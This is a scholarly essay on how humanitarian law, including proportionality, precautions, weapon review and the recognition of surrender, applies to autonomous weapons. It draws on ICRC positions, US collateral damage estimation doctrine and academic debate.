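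Using an autonomous weapon does not excuse its user from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a guided missile would give a person time to notice civilians and an autonomous weapon would not, the ICRC thinks the law may require the user to choose the missile. The law may also require the user to choose an autonomous weapon that a person can quickly deactivate over one that nobody can stop.

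Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they are aiming at something civilian or specially protected, or that the harm to civilians would be disproportionate. For example, an operator who sees a red cross on the vehicle the munition is diving towards must abort. Unlike the duties in 57(2)(a), this duty is not limited to specified people, so it also covers a pilot or gunner who had no part in the planning.

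The ICRC reads the duty broadly. On a narrow reading, it would never apply to a munition that nobody watches, because nothing would become apparent to anyone. The ICRC holds that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves, and that designers must let users monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. If that is impossible, the weapon needs a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its purpose.

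If jamming unexpectedly cuts the link, the operator cannot cancel the attack, and the law does not require them to. But an operator who knew that the enemy was jamming the area took the risk of losing it when choosing the munition, and should have considered that risk then as part of the duty to minimise civilian harm.

### Weapon review

Article 36 applies long before anyone plans an attack. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they need to predict what it will do. The ICRC adds that a state must review a weapon again if a modification changes how it works, for example if machine-learning software alters how it selects targets.

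In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) agree that one review before deployment is not enough for software that keeps changing. They also point out that people can change how they use a system. Project Maven, a Pentagon system, began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later repurposed it for targeting, which a review of its original use would not have covered.

It is less certain that customary law requires states outside the Protocol to review weapons. Assaad and Dorsey say only that it "arguably" does. The ICRC cites customary rules for the duties of distinction and precaution, but only the treaty for weapon review.

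A review also needs to test whether a system's answers depend on the facts, as well as how often they are right. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a tank crew aiming at a military building while a usually reliable data feed shows civilians walking past. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence civilians really are walking past. The crew's belief is true and seems justified, but it fails Nozick's test for knowledge because the crew would have believed it even if the street had been empty. To find such a fault, reviewers would have to change the scene and see whether the system's answer changed too.

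### How many attacks one launch contains

Article 49 defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, even a defensive one, but has no rule for telling one attack from the next. Suppose one command releases six munitions into the box, and they strike six vehicles over 40 minutes. There are at least three ways to count the attacks, and people have a different task under each.

| Reading | Number of attacks | When a person must judge |
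|---|---|---|
| The whole operation is one attack | 1 | Once, before launch, for the operation as a whole |
| Each strike is an attack that begins at activation | 6 | Before launch, for every strike that might occur |
| Each strike is an attack that begins when a munition selects its target | 6 | Six times, during the flight |

The first reading requires the least of the commander, and it requires less per strike as the operation grows. Six hundred munitions released over a month could count as one attack. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. Munitions that hit vehicles one at a time do not bombard the whole town, so the rule doesn't settle whether those strikes form one attack, but it is a reason not to let attackers define an attack however they like.

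Several states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, insist that attackers may assess military advantage for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for connected strikes within a finite operation, such as when munitions destroy radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system. It would assess unconnected strikes separately.

The third reading matches ordinary language, in which a vehicle hit in the 35th minute was attacked in the 35th minute. But if only people may make the legal judgement, this reading would rule out every unsupervised weapon, because nobody is there to make that judgement when the weapon selects a target.

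The ICRC chooses the second reading. It argues that people must make the legal assessment, and that they can do so only before activation because the weapon acts without them afterwards. It also points to the law on mines, under which several rules on attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. The first argument will not persuade anyone who thinks a machine may make the assessment, but the comparison with mines doesn't depend on the premise that people must make it.

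On this reading, a single launch command requires a judgement about every strike that might follow. If the operator's information about traffic is reliable for ten minutes, a 40-minute search is too long unless someone renews the decision three times. The ICRC concludes that users can make this judgement only under strict limits, including on targets, area and time.

### Whether a machine may make the judgement

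The ICRC holds that the law on attacks applies to people, because states and armed groups are abstract entities that can apply the law only through human beings. Software may carry out technical tasks, such as matching a shape to a target profile, but a person must decide whether the attack is lawful and whether the software is good enough for it. The example of the thief at the military base shows why the ICRC does not think engineers can reduce the rules to numbers in a profile. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, says that a system trained on examples needs precise labels, which deliberately vague legal terms may not supply.

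Jensen replies that Article 57 prescribes an analysis and does not require a human to perform it. If a machine can do the analysis as well as a human or better, he argues, civilians gain from letting it. Jensen therefore proposes the standard of the "best application possible" instead of the "best application humanly possible". Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued similarly in 2019 that the treaties do not seek to enhance human control as such. Among governments, Greece and Germany have supported a degree of human control over selecting and attacking targets, while Britain has preferred to spread human control across a weapon's whole life.

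Compliance depends on more than the result of an attack. A commander who fires blindly and happens to hit only tanks has still broken the duty to verify targets. A commander who takes every feasible precaution and kills a family whom nobody could have detected may have complied. Jensen's argument is consistent with this because it requires the analysis to take place. The disagreement among governments is weaker support for Jensen's argument, because it shows that states have not agreed on a new requirement but leaves open what the existing text requires.

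Both sides accept that people remain responsible. Jensen reads "plan or decide" as including those who order autonomous weapons into battle. The two sides disagree about whether these people must make the legal judgement themselves or may rely on a machine to make it.

Software also needs a figure for how much doubt is acceptable, and the Protocol doesn't provide one. Suppose a weapon attacks only when it estimates at least a 95% probability that a target is military, and its estimates are accurate. Of the targets it attacks at exactly 95%, one in twenty would be civilian. Whoever chooses the 95% makes a legal judgement in advance for every later strike, without having seen any of the targets.

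This matters little for an incoming missile over open sea, but much more for the thief. A current AI model could probably explain why the thief's purpose matters, but a weapon would need evidence of that purpose to apply the rule, and its sensors may provide none.

### Refusing unlawful orders

An unlawful attack often takes several people, and the law binds each of them separately. Under customary law, soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, one whose illegality is obvious. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, people accused of war crimes can plead that they were following orders only if they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, but an order to strike a building that later turns out to have been a school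 may not be.

In October 1956, Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim shot dead villagers who were returning from work and did not know that a curfew had begun. In neighbouring villages, officers with the same orders mostly held their fire. The military court that convicted several of the men compared the unlawfulness of a manifestly unlawful order to a black flag flying over it.

The duty to refuse can stop an attack that a commander wants. A munition has no such duty, so if a commander enters the hospital as a target, the munition will strike it unless engineers have programmed it not to or someone intervenes. The people who prepare and launch the munition can still refuse, but there may be fewer of them. Suppose an attack needs ten soldiers, any of whom can stop it, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is about 35%. If two people can launch the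 same attack with autonomous weapons, the chance that both comply is 81%. Real soldiers influence one another, so the difference may be smaller.

A programmed prohibition could be more reliable than a frightened gunner's refusal. Threats have no effect on a munition programmed never to attack a listed hospital. But no list covers every possible crime, and anyone who controls the software can delete the hospital from the list.

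### The freedom not to fire

Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot at an enemy soldier who ran along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell saw him as a fellow creature.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against autonomous weapons while assuming, for the sake of argument, that the weapons comply with humanitarian law at least as well as people do. The law permits force against lawful targets but never obliges anyone to use it, so a soldier can decline to fire out of compassion, on principle or on a whim. If a machine takes the last step, they argue, the person under attack can no longer hope for this. They see that as a loss of human dignity, and fear that armies would always use all the force the law allows. To prevent this, they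 want a person to be able to intervene while the weapon is engaging a target, so an operator on the loop would be enough.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects to arguments from compassion because human emotions also include anger and cruelty, which lead soldiers to kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that they value the attacker's choice itself, whatever the motive. This makes their position more consistent but less attractive. People under attack have reason to value the chance of mercy, but little reason to value an attacker's freedom for its own sake if it also makes unlawful killing more likely. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon that greatly reduced harm could outweigh the loss of choice, but they do not say how large the reduction must be.

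Autonomous weapons also do not have to use all the force the law allows. The munition in the bridge mission stays 300 m from the hospital even where the law would permit a strike. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that programmed restraint would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to build weapons that imitate human mercy. Commanders can already program simpler kinds of restraint, though they cannot foresee cases like that of the man with the trousers.

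The freedom not to shoot is also narrower than the argument suggests. Humanitarian law does not oblige a gunner to shoot, but a lawful order may, and an army can punish him for disobeying it. Humanitarian law therefore protects a commander's freedom to hold fire better than a gunner's. Even when people decide on every shot, an artillery crew firing at map coordinates cannot see whether anyone is holding up his trousers.

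The formal freedom to reject a recommendation is too weak a test of meaningful human control. Shany and Shereshevsky treat decision-support systems more leniently because their users keep that freedom. But a person who fires whenever a light bulb comes on has it too, and knows nothing about the target that could give them a reason to stop. The argument is strongest for a supervisor who can see a person about to be attacked and still has time to abort, and weak when the target is an incoming missile with nobody on board.

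Shany and Shereshevsky would allow autonomous weapons only if a state can show, preferably in an Article 36 weapon review, that better compliance makes up for what is lost. Reviewers can estimate from trials how often a weapon would strike civilians, but they would find it much harder to estimate how many enemy soldiers a human gunner would have spared.

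## How proportionality is judged before an autonomous attack

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful if the attacker should expect it to harm too many civilians. Suppose an enemy tank in the bridge mission stops beside a farmhouse with a family inside, well away from the hospital and the border. The tank is a lawful target, but someone has to judge whether destroying it justifies the danger to the family. With an autonomous weapon, that person has to make this judgment before anyone knows the tank will stop there.

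### Expected harm and anticipated advantage

The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, civilian injuries and damage to civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

The proportionality rule compares two forecasts, the expected civilian harm and the anticipated military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013), a legal defence of autonomous weapons, gives the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen. The attacker has not broken the rule if five deaths were not excessive for the anticipated advantage. By the same logic, someone who expects fifteen deaths for a trivial gain has broken it even if the building they attack turns out to be empty.

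The law has no accepted definition of "excessive". Schmitt and Thurnher reject the idea that it means comparing the number of dead civilians with the number of dead fighters. The greater the advantage an attacker can reasonably expect, the more civilian harm the law tolerates, and each case depends on its circumstances. Armed forces have a detailed procedure for estimating the expected harm of a strike, *h*, but they leave the anticipated advantage, *a*, largely to the commander's judgement.

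### How American forces estimate civilian harm

The American procedure is public in an edition that a classified one has since replaced, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Before an attack, staff must answer five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
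3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive compared with the advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

For the second question, analysts draw a "collateral effects radius" around the target. In the early stages of the analysis, a person in a summer-weight uniform standing in the open outside this radius has less than a 10% chance of being seriously wounded. The radius includes an allowance for error. If 90% of a weapon's hits land within *D* metres of the aim point, and the target's true position is within *L* metres of the estimated one 90% of the time, the allowance is √(*D*² + *L*²). For example, if *D* = 8 and *L* = 6, the allowance is 10 m.

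The analysis has up to five levels, each more detailed than the one before.

| Level | What analysts assume | When the estimate is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | No civilian or protected object within the radius |
| 2. General | A precision-guided weapon | The same, usually with a smaller radius |
| 3. Weapon choice | A particular warhead and fuse | The same, with the radius for that weapon |
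| 4. Refined | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | No building close enough for the blast to damage it significantly |
| 5. Casualties | A number of people in each affected place | Expected casualties at or below a set limit |

Analysts normally stop at the first level that gives a low estimate. Each further level adds restrictions on the attack, which protect civilians but can make the mission harder or more dangerous for friendly forces. Some targets, including buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians, always go to level 5.

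An attack with a low estimate can still cause harm. If 20 people stand just outside the radius at level 3 and each has a 9% chance of a serious wound, the attacker should expect about two serious wounds.

At level 5, analysts calculate:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose the farmhouse has two floors, each 50 by 40 feet, for a total area of 4,000 square feet. If a quarter of it lies within the radius, the affected area is 1,000 square feet. Each regional command has its own table of population densities, and suppose the one used here lists one person per 1,000 square feet by day and three at night for this kind of house. The casualty factor is 1 if any part of the house lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the house extends only into the outer half. With a factor of 1, the estimate is one casualty by day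 and three at night.

The analysts compare this estimate with a casualty threshold, officially the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". The president or defence secretary sets the threshold for an operation, or a regional commander sets it if they have not. With a threshold of two, the strike would be rated low but restricted to daytime. If the estimate stayed above the threshold at all times of day and on special occasions, the president or defence secretary would have to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that power.

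### Estimating harm around a target nobody has found

The procedure is harder to apply when nobody knows where the weapon will explode. For moving targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let analysts draw a circle with the same radius around each house the target might pass, instead of around the target. Engineers could program these circles into the munition as areas it may not strike. With 40 isolated houses in the box and a radius of 50 m, the circles would cover about 0.31 km², or 1.3% of the box. They would probably prevent more than 1.3% of strikes, because houses and vehicles both tend to be near roads.

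Circles around houses do not protect people on the move, because the procedure leaves out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence analysts cannot predict. It also leaves out weapon malfunctions and secondary explosions, such as ammunition blowing up inside a tank. If a bus with 20 passengers overtakes the tank just before the munition hits, the estimate made before launch may still be zero.

Analysts must include any tents they see, so they would count the families who pitched tents around the hospital. If they do not know how many people live in the tents, they use the population density for scattered, poor rural houses, which could be much too low for a crowded camp.

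Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that engineers could program an autonomous weapon to make such estimates itself. Assaad and Dorsey are more sceptical. They report that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality and damage estimation into military AI, and that doing so is arguably impossible. Software could already do the arithmetic in 2009, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff's edition of the same instruction listed two approved tools. Good inputs are harder to get. At level 4, analysts need to know how nearby buildings are constructed, which takes time and a lot of intelligence work. A munition could carry the population table, including its column for special events, but someone would still have to tell it when an event, such as a wedding at a farmhouse, was taking place.

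### How accurate the estimates are

Little public evidence shows how well these estimates match later counts of the dead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. The tables round each radius up, which makes the estimates more cautious, but the estimates are too low in that they leave out passers-by and secondary explosions.

Defense Daily quotes a proposal to find out whether the American model systematically over- or underestimates civilian casualties, and to recalibrate it if so. Overestimates would matter too, because they can stop commanders from making lawful strikes. In another Defense Daily article, the Pentagon says that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. The Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem*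 credits drones with greatly reducing civilian casualties, but lists the limits of the estimation method among the causes of the remaining casualties. None of these sources shows how far a typical estimate is from the number of casualties counted later.

Misidentified targets are a larger problem. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, feedback from operations indicates that they cause most collateral damage incidents. Suppose an armed force carries out 100 strikes, each with an estimate of 0.2 civilian deaths, so it expects 20 in total. In five of them, it mistakes a family home for an enemy post and kills six residents each time. If the estimates for the other 95 strikes are right on average, those strikes kill about 19 civilians, and the total is about 49. The estimates did not count the 30 residents because analysts believed they were fighters.

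Lawyers would discuss a munition's mistakes in identifying targets mainly under the rules on distinction and precautions, so a proportionality check may never include them. But a commander who knows that a munition sometimes mistakes a minibus for a troop carrier can expect civilian harm from such mistakes, and should include it when deciding whether to launch.

### What a casualty threshold leaves out

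Reporting on Israeli strikes in Gaza made casualty thresholds widely known, but American forces were using them long before. Suppose a commander may approve any strike estimated to kill up to five civilians, and staff propose ten strikes, each estimated to kill four. All ten pass, with an expected total of 40 deaths. Meeting the threshold does not establish that any of the strikes was worth four lives.

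The threshold tests only whether *h* ≤ 5, whereas the law prohibits a strike if *h* is excessive for the particular *a*. A strike estimated to cause four deaths passes even if the target is a lorry carrying spare tyres, though it would probably be unlawful. A strike estimated to cause eight deaths exceeds the threshold but might be lawful if it destroyed a launcher about to fire rockets at a crowded town. It therefore makes sense to refer strikes above the threshold to a higher authority instead of forbidding them all.

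A threshold per strike also does not limit the total number of deaths. One strike with an estimate of eight deaths needs higher approval, but two strikes with estimates of four each do not. Because the estimate is an average, "four expected deaths" may mean that four people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 10% chance of killing forty.

Schmitt and Thurnher describe collateral damage estimation as a policy tool for deciding who must approve an attack. The commander who approves it still has to judge proportionality. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents its method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. That description fits a commander who reads an estimate and then decides. But if a munition strikes whenever its own estimate is below a programmed limit, there is no later decision for the estimate to support.

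The Pentagon removed its threshold for civilian casualties from doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that without a threshold, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. That is a good reason to keep one, although planners may come to treat it as an allowance. If four deaths are below the threshold, they have less reason to look for a weapon that would cause none. Someone still has to choose a threshold for an autonomous weapon that may strike near civilians, even if doctrine no longer requires one for human commanders.

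### The third tank

Military advantage can change faster than anyone updates a setting. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that destroying a command post brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is already in disarray. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops also brings more advantage than destroying one far from the front.

Each strike by a weapon can also change the military advantage of the next. Suppose three enemy tanks threaten the brigade's river crossing. The crossing has a 60% chance of failing with all three tanks in action, 30% with two, 10% with one and 5% with none.

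| Tank destroyed | Reduction in the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| First | 30 percentage points |
| Second | 20 percentage points |
| Third | 5 percentage points |

If one expected civilian death is the most the commander could justify for the first tank, one expected death is hard to justify for the third, which brings a sixth of the advantage. A munition with a fixed limit of one death per tank would not account for this difference.

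The advantage of destroying a tank can also rise as others are destroyed. If a single tank could stop the crossing, destroying two achieves little until the third is gone. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that future software could raise its limit on civilian harm when it finds a concentration of tanks, because together they pose a greater threat. That is reasonable for the first strike, but the software would have to lower the limit again once most of the tanks had been destroyed. If several munitions were searching the same area, each would need data on what the others had destroyed.

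A simpler precaution is to limit the number of strikes. If the munition can strike at most twice, with a limit of one expected death per strike, the total expected harm cannot exceed two deaths, and nobody has to rely on the munition to value the third tank correctly. But the military advantage may also disappear for reasons unrelated to the strikes. If the brigade cancels its crossing after 20 minutes, even the first tank may no longer be worth the risk to the family, and the operator may have a duty to cancel the attack.

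### Whether limits set before launch are enough

Schmitt and Thurnher believe people can judge proportionality in advance by setting a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. Since the military advantage varies, they want this limit to be either very conservative or adjustable, possibly by remote control during the mission. They consider one civilian per tank generally reasonable in intense fighting. If destroying a tank would not justify even that much harm, the commander should not use a weapon with a fixed limit. They think the limit need not be precise, because the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol allows "a fairly broad margin of judgment".

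A fixed limit on expected civilian harm guarantees proportionality only if harm up to that limit would not be excessive for the least valuable strike the weapon might make. In the example of the crossing, that is the strike on the third tank. If the weapon might also hit a tank that can no longer move or fire, the military advantage of hitting it could be close to zero. The limit would then have to be zero, and the weapon could attack only where no civilian harm was expected.

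Such a limit makes sense at sea or in an empty desert, provided the estimate of zero is reliable. Elsewhere it creates a military disadvantage. The munition would have to spare the tank beside the farmhouse even if that tank were shelling the brigade, although a commander might lawfully decide to destroy it.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that a robot could not judge proportionality, because the judgement takes more than weighing numbers and no programmer could reproduce the human psychology involved. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that people also face situations they did not foresee, and that the law requires reasonable decisions, not perfect ones. But they too doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage well. They expected people to make the judgement when launching a weapon, programming it or changing its settings.

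The 2012 prediction is now less secure. A current language model could probably name the main considerations in the farmhouse case, though it might still judge badly in combat.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, raises a different objection, which applies however capable machines are. He argues that people must not hand over the authority to start using lethal force. In his view, they have a duty to determine whether such force is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case", and to make a considered and informed decision before taking human lives. A commander who allows one civilian death per tank has made a general decision about tanks, without considering the particular family in a farmhouse who might be killed.

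An artillery commander may not see the family either, but knows where the shells will land and can ask who lives there. The commander of an autonomous weapon can do something similar only if the box is small enough for staff to examine every place the weapon might strike. That could be possible for a few square kilometres of desert, but probably not for a town. Asaro's objection is therefore strongest against long searches over populated areas, where "one civilian per tank" has to cover hundreds of different situations.

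### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even a commander who knows all the facts may not find a single right answer. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the reasons for two options often show neither that one is better nor that both are equally good. In an example Kozlovski takes from Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but it would be odd to say they have exactly the same value.

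Slightly improving one option can help show whether two options are tied. If law and another career were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, yet many people would still be undecided after the raise. Similarly, a commander who is torn over a strike expected to kill four civilians may be just as torn if the estimate falls to three. The family's lives and the safety of the crossing have no common unit of measurement, and more data or computing power would not supply one.

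This is a problem for tracking, which requires a weapon's behaviour to change with the relevant human reasons. If those reasons leave both striking and holding fire reasonable, it is unclear what the weapon should do. Kozlovski argues that the proximity scale cannot help, because giving each reason a "proximity value" presupposes a unit of measurement that may not exist. This criticism is only partly convincing, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sample rule depends only on which reason is closer to the act, and people can rank reasons without measuring their weight. But the scale does not solve the commander's problem, because proportionality requires someone to weigh harm against advantage within a single legal rule.

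Kozlovski describes two ways to choose in such cases but does not develop either for weapons. One is to adopt a more precise version of a vague standard, even though other versions would also be reasonable. Schmitt and Thurnher's limit of one civilian per tank could be understood this way. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks people can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it. A commander might decide, for instance, that this force will not risk civilian lives to destroy single tanks.

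Either way, tracking can still be defined clearly. The weapon must never make a strike that the reasons rule out. Where they leave the choice open, it must follow the commander's decision, so that a different decision would have changed what it did. Two commanders could then give opposite instructions for the farmhouse, and both weapons could be under meaningful human control. If the limit were a factory setting that nobody had considered, no commander's decision would explain the strike.

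Kozlovski's military example is an officer who must respond to a mutiny and weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. Unlike that officer, a weapon can hold fire in the open cases until a commander has decided, because humanitarian law never obliges anyone to strike. This may put the commander's own soldiers at risk, but it keeps the weapon from killing a family without a human decision.

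Tracing also requires a record of the advantage the commander expected when they set the limit, and of the changes that would make the limit too high. The commander would need this record to explain later why destroying the tank justified the risk to the family. "The estimate was 0.8 and the limit was 1" would explain only why the munition struck the tank. Kozlovski gives a similar example, in which an AI meal planner recommends a banana instead of a pear and explains that bananas are creamy. That is a reason to choose the banana, but it does not compare the banana with the pear.

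## Recognising surrender and wounded fighters

Humanitarian law protects some enemy soldiers as well as civilians. In the bridge mission, a tank commander may be a lawful target one minute and protected the next, because he has raised his hands or a wound has left him unconscious. This can happen without any change in his uniform, rifle or position.

### Who is hors de combat

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat, meaning out of the fight. The term covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. A soldier with a broken leg who keeps firing is therefore still a lawful target.

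Customary law contains the same rule, as Buchan (2018) explains in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, so the rule also binds states that have not joined the Protocol and applies in civil wars. Armies have no military need to kill people who have stopped fighting. They also benefit from the rule, because enemies who expect to be killed after surrendering have reason to keep fighting. Article 40 also forbids commanders to order that there be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter.

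The treaties don't list the signals that count as surrender. Buchan proposes asking whether the soldiers did something that clearly showed they no longer intended to fight, whether the other side could reasonably notice it in the circumstances, and whether the soldiers submitted unconditionally to their captors.

*The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) reports that many military manuals accept laying down weapons and raising the hands as a sign of surrender. But the standard commentary on the Protocol allows a soldier caught by surprise to surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon. The ICRC counts a white flag as a sign of surrender, but several states hold that it is only a request for talks. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, a British lieutenant and two soldiers walked towards a white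 flag to accept what they took for a surrender, and enemy fire killed them. Accounts differ, but apparently one group of Argentines was surrendering while another was not.

Wounded soldiers need not give any particular signal if they are obviously hors de combat, according to a legal commentary quoted by the Case Matrix Network, which publishes resources for prosecuting international crimes.

### A profile that misses the gesture

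To meet the tracking condition, a weapon may have to respond to a single movement of the arms. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) suggests that a weapon might identify enemy infantry by detecting a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm.

Suppose a soldier lays his rifle at his feet and raises his hands. He is as warm as before and the rifle is still within half a metre, so he still fits the weapon's target profile. Tracking requires that the weapon would not fire at him if he surrendered, but this weapon would. Even a perfect firearm detector would not prevent this, because the rifle is still beside him.

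A wounded man lying beside his rifle also fits the weapon's target profile, and so does the medic kneeling over him. A rule against firing at people with raised hands would protect a soldier who is surrendering, but not the wounded man or the medic. On a heat camera, an unconscious soldier may look much like a sniper lying in wait. A commander could have the weapon spare everyone who lies still, which would protect the wounded but would also spare some snipers.

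### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow accepts that machines may soon be able to tell military targets from civilian ones in some settings, but argues that recognising surrender is harder. The weapon has to identify what people are doing as well as what they are. The signals also vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising surrender ultimately means recognising intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so clear that the enemy could not reasonably miss it.

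Perfidy, which means exploiting an enemy's trust in the protections of the law, makes the task even harder. The standard example is feigned surrender. In at least two ambushes in Iraq in 2003, fighters pretended to surrender and then opened fire when US Marines approached. Afterwards, according to Jasutis and colleagues, American soldiers were far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did not behave correctly while surrendering. In 2001 the head of the Sri Lankan army said that the Tamil Tigers, a rebel group, hid suicide bombers among surrendering fighters, and that few of his soldiers would risk taking prisoners.

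A weapon that attacked soldiers it classified as faking surrender would probably kill mostly soldiers who had genuinely surrendered. Suppose 100 groups of soldiers raise their hands and two are pretending. If the software detects 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will flag 1.8 fake surrenders and 9.8 genuine ones on average. About 84% of the groups the weapon then attacked would have surrendered in good faith.

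If the weapon always holds fire instead, soldiers can raise their hands whenever it appears and start fighting again once it has gone. Sparrow calls this tactic unethical and illegal. Its illegality is less clear, because Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, and a soldier who only tricks a munition into flying away may have done none of these.

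Sparrow considers three standards for how reliably a weapon should recognise surrender: as well as soldiers do in practice, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. Suppose soldiers who make that effort recognise 95% of surrenders, but the average in battle is 85% because some soldiers don't look. A weapon that recognises 90% meets the lowest standard but not the middle one. Replacing average soldiers with it would save some lives, but a surrendering soldier would still be safer facing a careful opponent. The middle standard fits Article 41 best, because the article refers to what an attacker *should* recognise.

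Sparrow wrote in 2015 that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving machine in natural light, and expected recognising surrender to stay difficult for perhaps several decades. Part of this argument is now out of date, because a current AI model could probably identify raised hands in a clear photograph and explain what they mean. However, a munition may have only a few seconds of blurred heat images taken through smoke.

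### Artillery, torpedoes and mines

Other lawful weapons cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo, which may run for up to 40 minutes at maximum range. If the target ship surrenders in that time, its sinking is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a lawful target when the crew fired. An artillery shell raises the same problem over a shorter time.

The munition in the bridge mission also flies for up to 40 minutes. But the submarine's crew chose one ship and could check whether it was surrendering before they fired, while the munition's operator has not seen any of the tanks it may find. Sparrow describes weapons like the torpedo as on a "tight leash" and those that search for a long time, or among many possible targets, as on a "long leash". On a long leash, the weapon has to recognise surrender, rather than the person who launches it.

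The danger depends on how long soldiers who surrender wait for someone to take them prisoner. If three soldiers an hour surrender in an area and each waits 20 minutes, there is on average one surrendered soldier there at any moment. A longer search gives the weapon more opportunities to find one, although the average stays the same.

Sparrow also asks whether giving a weapon a long leash denies quarter. It does if the law requires commanders to safeguard the opportunity to surrender. If the law only forbids them to remove that opportunity on purpose, a commander who wishes the weapon could recognise surrender has not broken the law. Sparrow leaves the question open and admits to being undecided about such weapons in general.

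Mines are a poor precedent for weapons aimed at people. Anti-tank mines and moored naval mines remain legal although they cannot recognise surrender, but many states have banned anti-personnel mines, mainly because of the civilians they kill. An autonomous munition also differs from a mine or a shell because its camera may record a fighter raising his hands to surrender. A person who saw that image would have to hold fire, and it is hard to see why an army should escape that duty by arranging for nobody to look.

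### Machines can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has argued that robots can be more cautious than soldiers because they need not protect themselves. Holding fire during a fake surrender could get a Marine killed, but with an autonomous munition only the munition is at risk. Engineers can therefore program it to hold fire at the slightest sign of surrender and accept many false alarms.

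This is a good reason to program caution, but the weapon still needs to detect a sign of surrender or injury. If it responds only to body heat and a rifle, nothing will make it wait. Waiting may also endanger people elsewhere. If the tank crew is shelling the brigade, each minute of delay puts the brigade's soldiers at risk. The munition can also circle for only a limited time.

An autonomous munition cannot take prisoners. Under the US manual, an offer of surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Jasutis and colleagues give the example of a gun crew that fires at one aircraft and raises its hands seconds before a second one attacks, when the second pilot cannot land to capture them. This reasoning could mean that nobody can ever surrender to an autonomous munition. Sparrow rejects that conclusion, and Article 41 gives some support. It requires soldiers to release prisoners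 if unusual combat conditions prevent their evacuation, so an army may not kill people just because it cannot hold them.

But Sparrow warns that soldiers who surrender to a machine may be entitled to take up arms again if nobody collects them within a reasonable time. Armies might then come to regard every such surrender as a trick.

### Weapons that attack only vehicles or ships

Sparrow thinks the most promising solution is to limit autonomous weapons to certain targets. The table, which draws on Sparrow and on Jasutis and colleagues, compares how different forces surrender.

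| Who surrenders | Usual signal | What this means for a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | Weapons down, hands up | It must detect small movements among smoke and cover |
| Tank crew | Turret reversed, hatches open, crew on top of the tank or beside it | The crew stands where the warhead will explode |
| Surface ship | Flags and lights | Machines read such signals fairly well |
| Submarine | A call by underwater telephone, or surfacing with a white flag | Surrender is rarely an issue while it stays submerged |
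| Aircraft in flight | None that states agree on | Surrender is rarely an issue until the crew bails out |

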